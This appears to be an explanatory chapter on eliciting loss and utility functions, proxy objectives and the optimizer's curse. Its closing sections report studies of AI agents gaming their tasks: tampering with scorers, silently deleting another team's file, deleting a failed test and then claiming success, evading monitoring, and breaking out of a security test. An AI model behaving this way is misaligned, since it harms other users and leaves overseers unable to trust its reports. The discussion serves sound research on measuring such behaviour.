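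The usual reply to the objection is to report a full distribution and let each user apply their own loss. The scientist can do the updating without knowing who will use the result, because Bayes' rule does not involve the loss function. Given the whole distribution for blood, a purchasing manager can order 8 units to avoid a shortage, and an accountant can budget for the average of 3. If the scientist had published only the average, the manager could not have worked out the 8. Users with different priors also need the likelihood to do their own updating.

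Some users need a joint distribution rather than a separate distribution for each quantity. A regional blood bank that supplies two hospitals needs to know how likely both are to have a bad week at the same time. A physician with a do-no-harm loss needs the joint distribution of the same patient's outcomes with and without treatment, which the scientist can't estimate from a trial without further assumptions.

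When users insist on a single number, Gneiting recommends either announcing the loss in advance or naming an elicitable feature. In 2009 the US Census Bureau planned to judge its population estimates against the 2010 census by five measures, including root mean squared error and mean absolute percentage error. Gneiting points out that its staff could not design estimates to minimise both, because the mean does best on the first, while a much lower figure does best on the second when the distribution is skewed. He suggests that administrative or political leaders tell the staff which feature to estimate.

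## How can people be asked for a loss function that reflects their goals?

A physician may be sure that missing a disease is worse than treating a healthy patient, but unsure whether it is five or fifty times as bad. The simplest way to find out is to ask for ratings. *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions* (Coleman, 2025) proposes asking a user of population estimates to rate how acceptable various errors are, from 0% to 100%. Subtracting each rating from 100 gives a loss, and a regression fits a formula to the losses.

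Suppose the user rates one error at 60% and another at 80%, giving the errors losses of 40 and 20. An agent that minimises expected loss will treat a 50% chance of the first error as being as bad as a certainty of the second, but the user never agreed to that. Wakker and Deneffe, in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, object that ratings can rank outcomes correctly but still get the sizes of the differences between them wrong. The main alternatives involve asking the user about gambles.

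### The standard gamble and the certainty equivalent

In the *standard gamble*, the analyst gives the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The person chooses between getting an intermediate outcome for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The analyst varies p until the person is indifferent. The intermediate outcome then has a utility of p, just as the holiday in Bangkok had a utility of 3/4 in the earlier example.

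This method can supply the cost ratio for the medical test described earlier. Suppose full health has a utility of 1, death has a utility of 0, and a patient gives these answers:

| Certain outcome | Chance of full health that makes the gamble equally good |
|---|---|
| Healthy but treated | 95% |
| Sick and treated | 90% |
| Sick and untreated | 45% |

Treatment raises a sick patient's utility by 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45 and lowers a healthy patient's by 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. The ratio of these is 9, so the physician should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 10%. If the patient had said 98% instead of 95%, the ratio would be 22.5 and the threshold 4.3%. The patient with an 8.3% chance of disease would then get the treatment. Few people can reliably tell a 95% chance from a 98% chance, so the method is least dependable for mild harms, where small errors have a large effect on the ratio.

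The *certainty-equivalent* method fixes the gamble and varies the certain outcome. Suppose an operation gives a patient either 6 or 30 more years of life, with equal probability, and the patient considers this as good as 15 years for certain. If 6 years has a utility of 0 and 30 years has a utility of 1, then 15 years has a utility of 0.5. The patient is then asked which certain outcome is as good as an equal chance of 6 or 15 years. That outcome has a utility of 0.25, and further gambles give the utilities of other outcomes in the same way.

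The two methods should agree for anyone who satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* (Hershey and Schoemaker, 1985) tested this by asking the same people linked questions. The patient above, for example, should later say that 15 years for certain is as good as a 50% chance of 30 years. People's answers were seriously inconsistent in all four experiments. *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2005) reports that the standard gamble gave systematically higher utilities.

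Hershey and Schoemaker considered whether careless answers could be responsible, and found that random errors do cause bias, but not of this kind. Their preferred explanation is that the standard gamble changes what people compare the outcomes with. Someone offered 15 years for certain starts to think of those years as already theirs, so the gamble becomes a chance to gain 15 years or lose 9. If losses count λ times as much as gains, and the certain outcome's true utility is u, the person is indifferent when

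p(1 − u) = λ(1 − p)u

If u = 0.5 and λ = 2.25, a typical estimate from other experiments, then p is 0.69, so the analyst would record a utility of 0.69 for an outcome whose utility is 0.5.

### The trade-off method

Another possible cause is that people misjudge probabilities or give them the wrong weight. Wakker and Deneffe's *trade-off method*, published in 1996, avoids this problem because the probability cancels out. They asked people to imagine having one of two diseases that doctors could not tell apart, and choosing between two operations:

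| | With disease 1 | With disease 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Common operation | 5 years of life | 6 years |
| New operation | 2 years | Y years |

Each person named the value of Y that made the operations equally good. Call it x₁, and let q be the person's probability of having disease 2. Then

q u(x₁) + (1 − q) u(2) = q u(6) + (1 − q) u(5)

q [u(x₁) − u(6)] = (1 − q) [u(5) − u(2)]

The next question replaced the 6 years with x₁ and asked for a new value, x₂. The right-hand side stays the same, so

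u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u(6)

Each answer is therefore higher in utility than the last by the same amount, whatever q is. This holds even if the person distorts q, as long as they distort it the same way every time.

The average answers at the four steps were 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. If 6 years has a utility of 0 and 31.5 years has a utility of 1, then 11.3, 17.0 and 23.1 years have utilities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. Wakker and Deneffe also used the two older methods on the same people, though only 20 of the 41 answered the standard-gamble questions. The certainty-equivalent column below uses straight-line interpolation between the average answers.

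| Years of life | Trade-off | Certainty equivalent | Standard gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.3 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| 17.0 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| 23.1 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

Suppose a patient must choose between 17 years of life for certain and an operation with a 60% chance of 31.5 years and a 40% chance of 6 years. The operation has an expected utility of 0.60, so the patient should have it according to the first two columns and refuse it according to the third.

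If the trade-off utilities are right, loss aversion with λ = 2.25 predicts standard-gamble answers of 0.43, 0.69 and 0.87. The last two are very close to the observed answers, which supports Hershey and Schoemaker's explanation. The first prediction is too low, so something else must also be raising the answers. In a similar experiment about money, the standard gamble again gave higher utilities, but the difference was smaller, and the other two methods did not differ significantly.

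These experiments can't establish that the trade-off utilities are right, because nobody can observe a person's true utility. Everyone also answered the trade-off questions first and the standard-gamble questions last, so the order may explain some of the difference. In the trade-off method, each question uses the previous answer, so errors accumulate, and the error in the ninth answer is typically three times as large as in the first. Four people found that no lifespan was long enough for their last answer. Sixteen people in the two experiments added the same amount each time, which may have been a shortcut rather than a preference.

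Another remedy is to ask people to compare two gambles, without chaining the answers. In one of Bleichrodt and colleagues' questions, the first gamble gives a 35% chance of living with a chronic illness and the second gives a chance r of living in full health. Both otherwise lead to death. Someone who is indifferent at r = 28% gives the illness a utility of 0.28 / 0.35 = 0.8. When Bleichrodt and colleagues tested 65 economics students, answers to questions with a guaranteed outcome violated expected utility, but answers to questions with two gambles did not. Andreoni and Sprenger likewise found that expected utility works well when outcomes are far from certain but fails near certainty for about 40% of people. They reject distorted probabilities as the explanation and favour a direct liking for certainty. Researchers disagree about the cause, but both sets of results support keeping guaranteed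 outcomes out of the questions.

### Is there a stable utility to find?

An 80% chance of $10 and a 16% chance of $50 both pay $8 on average. Many people choose the first bet when offered both, but put a higher price on the second when they value each bet separately. Slovic and Lichtenstein demonstrated this *preference reversal* in three experiments in their 1971 paper, *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*. Someone who values the first bet at $7 and the second at $10 should be willing to buy the second for $10, exchange it for the first, and sell that for $7, losing $3.

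Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott expected it to disappear with better incentives and stricter controls, but it persisted. In *The causes of preference reversal* (1990), Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman attribute it mainly to people overpricing long shots. Asking people for a price draws their attention to the payoffs, since prices and payoffs are both in dollars, whereas asking them to choose draws more attention to the chance of winning.

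Inconsistent answers might also be noise. In a 1951 experiment, people repeatedly accepted or refused a gamble with a 1/3 chance of losing 5 cents and a 2/3 chance of winning a prize that varied in size. One person always refused when the prize was 7 cents or less and always accepted at 16 cents, but gave different answers on different days for prizes in between. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, allowed for this by offering people the same choices many times. Most of the reversals disappeared when the researchers inferred the value of each bet from these repeated choices, but the reversals were strong when the same people stated values directly.

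People's choices are fairly consistent with each other, and so are their stated prices, but the two imply different utilities. An analyst who asks only one kind of question can get a consistent utility function and miss the conflict. Questions about choices seem the better guide for an agent that will choose on someone's behalf, because they resemble the agent's task. But this resemblance does not prove that choices reflect the person's goals better than prices do. Someone may choose the safer bet because its high chance of winning stands out, and regret it on reflection.

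### Several goals at once

Most decisions affect more than one thing a person cares about. The usual approach is to score each attribute from 0 (the worst level under consideration) to 1 (the best), multiply the scores by weights that sum to one, and add the results:

U = w₁u₁(x₁) + w₂u₂(x₂) + …

For decisions under uncertainty, this formula requires *additive independence*, which means the person cares only about the probabilities of each attribute's levels, not about which levels occur together. The analyst can test this condition with two gambles. One gives an even chance of 20 years in full health or 2 years in poor health. The other gives an even chance of 20 years in poor health or 2 years in full health. Each attribute has the same probabilities in both gambles, so an additive utility function gives both the same expected utility. But most people would prefer the first gamble, because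 it pairs full health with the longer life.

Health researchers therefore often multiply instead, as Bleichrodt and colleagues do. If a year in poor health is worth half a year in full health, the first gamble is worth (20 + 1) / 2 = 10.5 healthy years, and the second is worth (10 + 2) / 2 = 6.

Even when the additive formula is suitable, people can't sensibly answer "How important is price?" without knowing how much the prices differ. Suppose a buyer values each day saved at $100 and is comparing suppliers whose prices run from $10,000 to $12,000 and whose delivery times run from 2 to 12 days. Going from the highest price to the lowest is worth $2,000, and going from the slowest delivery to the fastest is worth $1,000, so price should get a weight of 2/3 and delivery time a weight of 1/3.

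Now suppose a supplier quotes $20,000. The price range grows to $10,000, so the weights should change to 10/11 and 1/11. If the buyer keeps the old weights because price is still "twice as important", the agent will pay up to $500 for each day saved instead of $100, even though the buyer's goals have not changed.

*Swing weighting* avoids this mistake by including the ranges in the question. The buyer imagines a supplier with the worst price and the slowest delivery, and says which of the two they would rather improve to its best level. That change gets 100 points. The buyer then rates the other change relative to it, here at 50, and the analyst divides each score by the total of 150 to get the weights.

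### Amazon's supply-chain experiments

The new supply-chain policies that Amazon tests often improve some measures and worsen others. *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (Ng and Imbens, 2026) describes a system for deciding whether to launch such a policy. The system multiplies the estimated effect on each measure by a weight, adds the results, and compares the expected losses of launching the policy and rolling it back.

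The system computes the weights from exchange rates that managers give, such as how much they would invest in inventory to gain $1 of revenue. If one unit of measure A is worth 99 units of measure B, the list of exchange rates is [1, 99]. A unit of A should count 99 times as much as a unit of B, so the system takes the reciprocals, 1 and 1/99, and rescales them to sum to one. This gives weights of 0.99 and 0.01.

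Using the original numbers as weights would reverse the priorities. If a policy raises A by 2 and lowers B by 50, its correct score is 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 50 = 1.48, so Amazon should launch it. With weights of 1 and 99, the score is −4,948. This mistake is easy to make because Ng and Imbens's first formula multiplies each effect by the stated trade-off, and they invert it only later, when they calculate expected losses.

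Their loss function has another problem when launching costs money, because it counts a policy's benefit twice. If the benefit is V, launching has a loss of −V plus the launch cost, while rolling back has a loss of +V plus its own cost. Suppose the benefit is $60, launching costs $100, and rolling back costs nothing. The losses are 40 for launching and 60 for rolling back, so the system recommends launching a policy that loses $40. Removing V from the loss for rolling back would fix this. The problem doesn't affect their examples, which assume that the two costs are equal.

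Ng and Imbens discuss three ways to get the exchange rates. A business leader can state them, but other leaders may disagree. A statistical model can predict them, for example by estimating how much revenue faster delivery brings in, but often nobody can check the prediction. The system can also learn them from past decisions by keeping only the loss functions consistent with every recorded decision.

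The last method may find no loss function that fits every past decision. Suppose Amazon once launched a policy that raised revenue by $100,000 and reduced the share of fast deliveries by one percentage point. A point of fast delivery must be worth less than $100,000. If Amazon later rejected a policy that raised revenue by $150,000 for the same reduction, a point must be worth more than $150,000. No value satisfies both conditions, and one such pair among a thousand decisions by different managers is enough to rule out every loss function. Allowing for occasional mistakes would solve this problem, but if most past decisions were bad, the system would learn to repeat them. Past choices also depend on what managers believed about each policy, which makes it harder to infer what they valued.

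### Costs for a bacon factory

In *How to elicit a cost function?*, Commeau and Parent (2015) tried to work out how many packs of diced bacon a French factory should test for *Listeria*, a bacterium that can cause fatal food poisoning. No manufacturer would take the time to answer their questions, so they asked an expert on the pork industry. The expert estimated how much three responses would cost the factory at three levels of contamination, including fines from its retailer. The table shows the first estimates and, after each arrow, the final ones.

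| Contamination | Do nothing | Small correction | Large correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | €0 | €4,250 | €14,000 |
| Medium | €4,200 → €6,200 | €8,350 → €6,100 | €18,000 → €14,900 |
| High | €90,000 | €93,300 → €31,300 | €99,000 → €27,500 |

In the first version, doing nothing was the cheapest response at every contamination level, so the factory had no reason to test anything. The expert had assumed that corrections would barely reduce the fines. At medium contamination, for example, a correction costing €4,250 lowered the fine by only €100. Commeau and Parent suggest that the expert had never thought about costs in this way and may have been reluctant to imagine disasters.

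They kept the costs that were easiest to imagine, raised the fine for medium contamination, and assumed that a small correction would cut fines to 30% and a large one to 15%. The expert approved the result. The best plan was then to test 16 packs instead of the one the factory had been testing, make a small correction after 5 to 11 positive results, and make a large one after 12 or more.

A good test of a loss function is whether the right response costs least at each known level of contamination, because people often know what they should do better than they know what it costs. But here the analysts changed the costs until the table passed, and at medium contamination it passes by only €100. The first table may also have described the factory's finances correctly, since the factory gains little by correcting if the retailer fines it almost as much as it would without a correction. But that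 table leaves out the harm to people who eat the bacon.

Commeau and Parent had more success working backwards from a standard testing plan, which samples 90 items and rejects the batch if more than 5 are defective. They calculated that, with a plausible prior, this plan is best if releasing a defective item costs about 17 times the item's value. Most of the managers they met found this at least interesting, and many preferred to set such costs themselves rather than choose error rates.

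### A health loss from conjoint analysis

*Conjoint analysis* infers the weight people give to each attribute from their responses to descriptions of whole options, such as treatments that differ in effectiveness, side effects and price. *Estimating the Bayesian loss function* (Bala and Mauskopf, 2001) proposes using it to estimate a loss function for health decisions, measured in money, and illustrates the method with data from a pilot study. Health economists more often measure outcomes in quality-adjusted life-years than in money, counting each year of life according to how healthy it is.

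Suppose a regression on people's choices gives this score for a treatment:

0.06 × (chance of remission, %) − 0.12 × (risk of serious side effects, %) − 0.002 × (price, $)

Dividing by the weight on price converts the score into dollars. One percentage point of remission is worth 0.06 / 0.002 = $30, and one point of side-effect risk costs $60. A drug that adds 10 points of remission and 2 points of risk for $150 is worth $300 − $120 − $150 = $30 more than no drug.

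Asking people to choose between treatments avoids preference reversals that can arise when they have to name a price for each one. But the dollar values inferred from their choices depend on who answers. Someone with little money will give price more weight, so the same improvement in health will appear to be worth less to them.

### Whose loss counts?

*Bayesian Decision Theory in Biostatistics* (Draper, 2009) describes a system for finding substandard hospitals by comparing actual deaths with predicted ones. To decide which patient data were worth collecting, Draper and colleagues needed a cost for each kind of wrong prediction. They priced a false prediction of death at $69.60 per patient, because it could lead to an unnecessary $5,000 audit of a hospital with about 72 such patients a year. Health experts judged a false prediction of survival, which could hide a bad hospital, to be twice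 as costly.

Patients might consider it far more than twice as bad. Draper points out that patients, doctors, hospitals, watchdog groups and regulators may not accept the same utility. He proposes building the cost of collecting each piece of data into the prior instead. This avoids asking for a utility, but it still makes a trade-off between cost and accuracy, and the people affected are less likely to notice that trade-off in the prior.

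Adding up everyone's utilities seems fair, but each person's utility has an arbitrary unit. Suppose a patients' group and hospital managers have these utilities for three policies:

| Policy | Patients | Managers | Sum | Sum with managers' utilities doubled | Sum with patients' utilities doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every hospital | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | **2.0** |
| Audit half | 0.7 | 0.4 | **1.1** | 1.5 | 1.8 |
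| Audit none | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | **2.0** | 1.0 |

The best policy is different for each column, but standard gambles can't show which column is right, because doubling one group's utilities doesn't change any of that group's own choices, even between gambles.

We could assume that everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1, but the result would then depend on which options are listed. Suppose someone proposes closing every hospital that fails an audit, which managers dread and patients like as much as auditing half. Managers now give closure a utility of 0, and their utilities for the other three policies rise to 0.8, 0.88 and 1. The sums become 1.8, 1.58 and 1.0, so auditing every hospital now has the highest total, although nobody's preferences have changed and nobody will choose closure. Measuring everything in money also provides a common unit, but it assumes that a dollar matters equally to rich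 and poor.

Using rankings instead of utilities does not solve the problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings satisfies a short list of mild conditions, one of which is that no single person always decides. Coleman cites this theorem to support the statistician Dennis Lindley's conclusion that "no coherent approach exists" for group decisions. That conclusion is too strong if people accept a way to compare one person's gains with another's, because a weighted sum of utilities is then coherent. But somebody has to choose the weights, and the stakeholders may disagree about those too.

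Sometimes the disagreement does not affect the decision. Coleman suggests checking whether several loss functions all give the same ranking. In one of Amazon's experiments, the policy worsened both measures, so Ng and Imbens could recommend rolling it back under any reasonable trade-off. In another, launching was right only for someone willing to give up at least 100 units of one measure for each unit of customer experience. A manager who would give up 150 would launch and one who would give up only 60 would not, but they can focus their discussion on that rate.

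## Why can an agent minimise its stated loss and still defeat the purpose?

An agent that followed the first cost table for the bacon factory would have calculated correctly but ignored the people who eat the bacon. Such a table is a *proxy objective*, a measurable objective that a designer gives an agent in place of the real goal. Even a complete objective can mislead an agent if its numbers contain random errors, because an agent searching for the best action tends to choose one whose errors make it look better than it is.

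### Leaving out something that matters

Suppose two goods share a budget of 1, and the true value of a split is the sum of the square roots of the two amounts. If the first good gets x, the true value is

√x + √(1 − x)

The designer's stated objective counts only the first good, so the agent moves the whole budget from an even split to that good. This lowers the true value from 1.41 to 1.

| Share of the budget for the first good | Stated objective | True value |
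|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.32 | 1.26 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 1.26 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

As the agent raises the share from 10%, the true value rises until the split is even and stays above its starting level until the share passes 90%. A designer who checked the results along the way could easily conclude that the objective was working. The last steps do the most harm, with the final 1% of the budget raising the stated objective by 0.005 and lowering the true value by 0.095.

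Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove when this kind of harm is unavoidable. In their model, a person cares about several attributes and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The agent's objective covers only some of the attributes, and the agent pursues it as far as it can. One of their examples is a company that ranks online content and cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. The system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16, and the company tells it to maximise only revenue and engagement. If it shifts resources evenly from the second pair to the first, the total rises to 20, when all four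 amounts are 5, and then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. In their simulation, every pair of attributes the company could choose to maximise eventually left it worse off than at the start.

The theorem has two conditions:

- For any level of true value, the states that are both feasible and at least that good form a bounded set. Pushing any attribute far enough in either direction therefore leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level.
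- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

When both conditions hold, an agent that fully optimises any incomplete objective will push the true value below any given level. The first condition holds, for example, if the contributions of the attributes add up, each unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and the value gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

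The second condition determines how far the true value can fall. In the square-root example, the omitted good can't fall below zero, so the true value never falls below 1. Suppose instead that each good contributes −e^(−s) to the true value, where s is its amount relative to today's, and the two amounts can't add up to more than zero. Today's true value is −2. If the omitted good can fall to −1, the true value ends at −3.1. If it can fall to −3, the true value ends at −20, and if it can fall to −10, at about −22,000.

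Some incomplete objectives are harmless. If a unit of the first good is always worth twice a unit of the second, and both use the same resources, an agent that maximises only the first good does what the designer wants. This case violates the first condition, because the true value can keep rising as the first good grows without limit and the second shrinks.

### What Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say avoids the harm

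One remedy is to forbid the agent from changing anything its objective does not mention. Suppose the first good gets 0.3 of the budget, the second gets 0.5, and 0.2 is unspent. An agent that has to leave the second good alone will spend the remainder on the first, which raises the true value from 1.25 to 1.41. If the budget is already split evenly with nothing left over, the agent will do nothing, which is also right. But the list of things to leave alone is long and mostly unknown, and a designer who could write it down could have included those things in the objective.

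The other remedy is to keep revising the objective. At regular intervals, the person names the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources, and the agent works on those until the next revision. When the first good has 10% of the budget, an extra unit of it is worth three times as much as an extra unit of the second, so the person names the first good. At 50%, an extra unit of either is worth the same, and the person switches the agent off. The person needs to know only which attributes matter most at the moment, which is much less than they would need to specify a complete loss function.

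The guarantee for this second remedy depends on strong assumptions. The agent must change the world slowly compared with the time between revisions, must not interfere with the revisions, and may reduce an unmentioned attribute only to free resources for a mentioned one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that without the last assumption, the only safe choice is to switch the agent off immediately. The person may be able to combine the two remedies by naming only the most and least valuable attributes at each step while the agent holds all the others fixed. This process reaches the best possible state if returns diminish smoothly. Other proposals have the agent treat its stated objective as evidence about the true one.

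### The best-looking option is usually overestimated

Now suppose the objective leaves nothing out, but the agent's estimates contain random errors. It compares 100 equally good options, and each estimate is unbiased, with an independent normal error that has a standard deviation of 1. The option with the highest estimate looks, on average, 2.5 units better than it is, because its error is the highest of the 100. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and argued that decision analysts did not appreciate it well enough.

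If the options really are equally good, the agent will get less than it expected but will lose nothing by its choice. It can lose a lot when it estimates some options more accurately than others. For example, it may also have a familiar option that it knows is worth 1, while all the unfamiliar ones are really worth 0.

| Unfamiliar options | Average overestimate of the best-looking one | Chance that it looks better than the familiar option |
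|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 40% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 82% |
| 100 | 2.51 | Over 99.9% |

An agent that can search more options will therefore make this mistake more often, unless its estimates also improve. The effect is weaker when the options differ greatly in true value, as Smith and Winkler confirmed after correcting an error in their original simulation. For example, if one option is really 5 units better than 99 others, the agent will nearly always choose it because it is better.

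The errors can come from the agent's beliefs or from its loss function. Suppose 100 treatments each have a 50% chance of success, a success is worth 100 units, and side effects cost 20 units, so every treatment is worth 30. If the agent knows the costs but estimates each chance of success with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the best-looking treatment will seem to be worth about 42.5. If it knows the chances but estimates each cost with a standard deviation of 5 units, the result is the same. If both estimates have independent errors of this size, the combined error has a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1 units, and the best-looking treatment will seem to be worth about 47.7. Care with either the prior or the loss function can't make up for carelessness with the other.

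Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which they call "disciplined skepticism". If the true values of the options have mean m and variance τ², and an estimate has error variance σ², the corrected estimate is

m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − m)

Suppose m is 0 and τ is 1. Option A has an estimate of 3 with an error of 2, and option B has an estimate of 2 with an error of 0.5. The corrected values are 0.6 for A and 1.6 for B, so the agent should choose B even though A had the higher estimate. When all the errors are the same size, the correction lowers expectations but doesn't change the ranking.

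The correction needs a value for τ, which is part of a prior. An agent that assumed τ = 1 for the 100 equally good options would still overestimate its choice by 1.25. The agent can estimate τ by comparing the spread of the estimates with the size of the errors. If 100 estimates with an error variance of 1 have a total variance of about 1, noise explains nearly all of the spread, so τ must be close to zero. Estimating τ this way uses a hierarchical prior, like the one for past drug trials. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used one, as did a similar paper published a year later.

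Shrinking estimates works for random errors because they are as likely to inflate one option's score as another's. It does not help when the objective includes one attribute and omits another, because the options that score best are then the ones that sacrifice the most of the omitted attribute. More data about the included attribute won't reveal this.

### How people write objectives for learning agents

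In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward (loss with the sign reversed) as possible. The reward that best matches the designer's purpose is often 1 for success and 0 for everything else. But an agent that almost never succeeds by chance learns very slowly from such a reward, so designers add rewards for progress and adjust them until the agent behaves well.

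*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a controlled study of experts designing rewards by trial and error. One problem was that the experts tended to reward each action according to how good they judged it to be in that situation, whereas the agent maximises the total reward over time. Suppose a robot should drive to a dock 10 steps away, where the run ends. The designer gives it 10 points for docking, 1 point for each step towards the dock, and nothing for a step away. Each reward looks sensible, and driving straight there earns 20 points. But with 200 steps available, the robot can earn 115 by going back and forth and docking on the last step. Taking away 1 point for each step away from the dock would remove the incentive to do this, because a round trip would then earn nothing.

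The other problem was overfitting. A designer who adjusts rewards until one learning algorithm behaves well may end up with rewards that work only for that algorithm and its settings. Booth and colleagues confirmed in separate computer experiments that this can happen. Good behaviour during design is therefore weak evidence that the objective is right, because a better learner may find a way to collect points that the first one missed.

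*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a later theoretical paper, suggests that rewarding whatever seems good can make an agent perform very badly. It analyses an agent that gets some reward for reaching a state that is useful only as a step towards the goal. In its main example, the reward for the means is a twentieth of the reward for the end. Suppose a delivery is worth 100 points and takes 50 steps, an average of 2 points per step, and the designer adds 5 points for each step that a van spends with a full tank, because vans need fuel. The van will earn the most points by staying at the pump. A full tank is valuable because it makes deliveries possible, and the objective already counts those.

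### How often current agents game their tasks

The AI agents that companies now sell are language models that can use tools. A user describes a task, and often a program checks the result. Developers train these agents partly by reinforcement learning on tasks with such checks, so an agent may have learned to pass the check instead of doing what the user wants. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

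The broadest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It runs 20 models through 25 scenarios that Gray Swan describes as ordinary tasks, and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent told to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report the deletion. The task specified freeing space but did not mention protecting the other team's work.

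| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceX) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results. The gap between the two OpenAI models is too small to mean much, but the range within Google's models, from 8% to 63%, suggests that how a developer builds and trains a model makes a large difference.

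*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. AISI counted a model as cheating if it went beyond the scope of the task or broke the test's rules, for instance by searching the internet for a published answer or attacking a system that was not the target. 茄子 (2026) reports in *最新安全评估报告* that, in cybersecurity tests of five models from mid-2026 or earlier, the share of runs with an attempt to cheat ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which had 475 runs. AISI cautions that such behaviour need not involve anything like a human intention to deceive.

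*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined successful runs by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating, so judging their ability by the pass rate would overestimate it by more than half.

Rates from real work are lower, at least for the most serious behaviour. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents. About 2% contained severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success, and about another 2% contained severe cases of agents evading monitoring. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests.

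The chance that an agent will cheat on a given user's task depends on whether the task offers a shortcut, so none of these percentages measures it. Some cheating also goes undetected. 茄子 reports that models did not always admit to cheating when AISI asked them, and that reading their written reasoning also missed cases. Efroni warns that both human inspectors and language-model judges can be unreliable, and builds known loopholes into tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. The resulting count is dependable for those loopholes but leaves out the use of any others.

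It is also unclear how much a model's cheating on small tasks reveals about its behaviour on large ones. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) takes its title from the view that it reveals a lot. InternetUA's report gives that view some support. It describes an August 2026 study by Anthropic in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously, and a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

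### Stating goals in words

A designer who can't list every attribute can describe the goal in ordinary language and rely on the agent to fill in the rest. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its public description of how its models should behave, is a detailed example. The October 2026 version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI made the change because models need good judgement in situations that their instructions do not address.

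The main gain is that guidance can cover harms nobody specified in advance. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that minimising harm includes accounting for an action's foreseeable consequences, and that the new version of the Model Spec expands the guidance on controlling and communicating side effects. An agent that followed this guidance would not have silently deleted the other team's file, even though nobody had assigned a loss to deleting it or thought of it beforehand. A numerical loss function could have prevented the deletion only if somebody had included a term for other people's files.

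Words are much less precise than numbers about trade-offs. A physician told to "minimise harm" still doesn't know whether missing a disease is 9 or 19 times as bad as treating a healthy patient. Two careful physicians could choose different ratios and so treat different patients. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, similarly complains that the Model Spec's five values often conflict, and that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

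The Spec settles some conflicts by rank. Each instruction has a level of authority, and OpenAI says that when two conflict, the model should give priority to the letter and spirit of the higher one. The model should refuse to help a user make a bomb, for example, because a safety rule outranks the request. Ranking avoids the need to decide how much of one goal to give up for another, but it works only when the conflicting instructions have different ranks. It also makes the choice of rank important. The 2026 version moved the control of side effects from the highest level to one that users can override. Mowshowitz regrets this change, though he reports a view that it will make no practical difference.

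An agent that follows instructions too literally repeats the problem of the omitted attribute, but one that "privately decides" what a person really wants may guess wrong and act on that guess, a risk that a formula does not create. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the Spec says that the model should raise considerations and leave the decision to the person. For example, it can point out that someone may regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of that regret as the person's decision. This protects people's control but requires the agent to ask more questions, and an agent working alone overnight may have nobody to ask.

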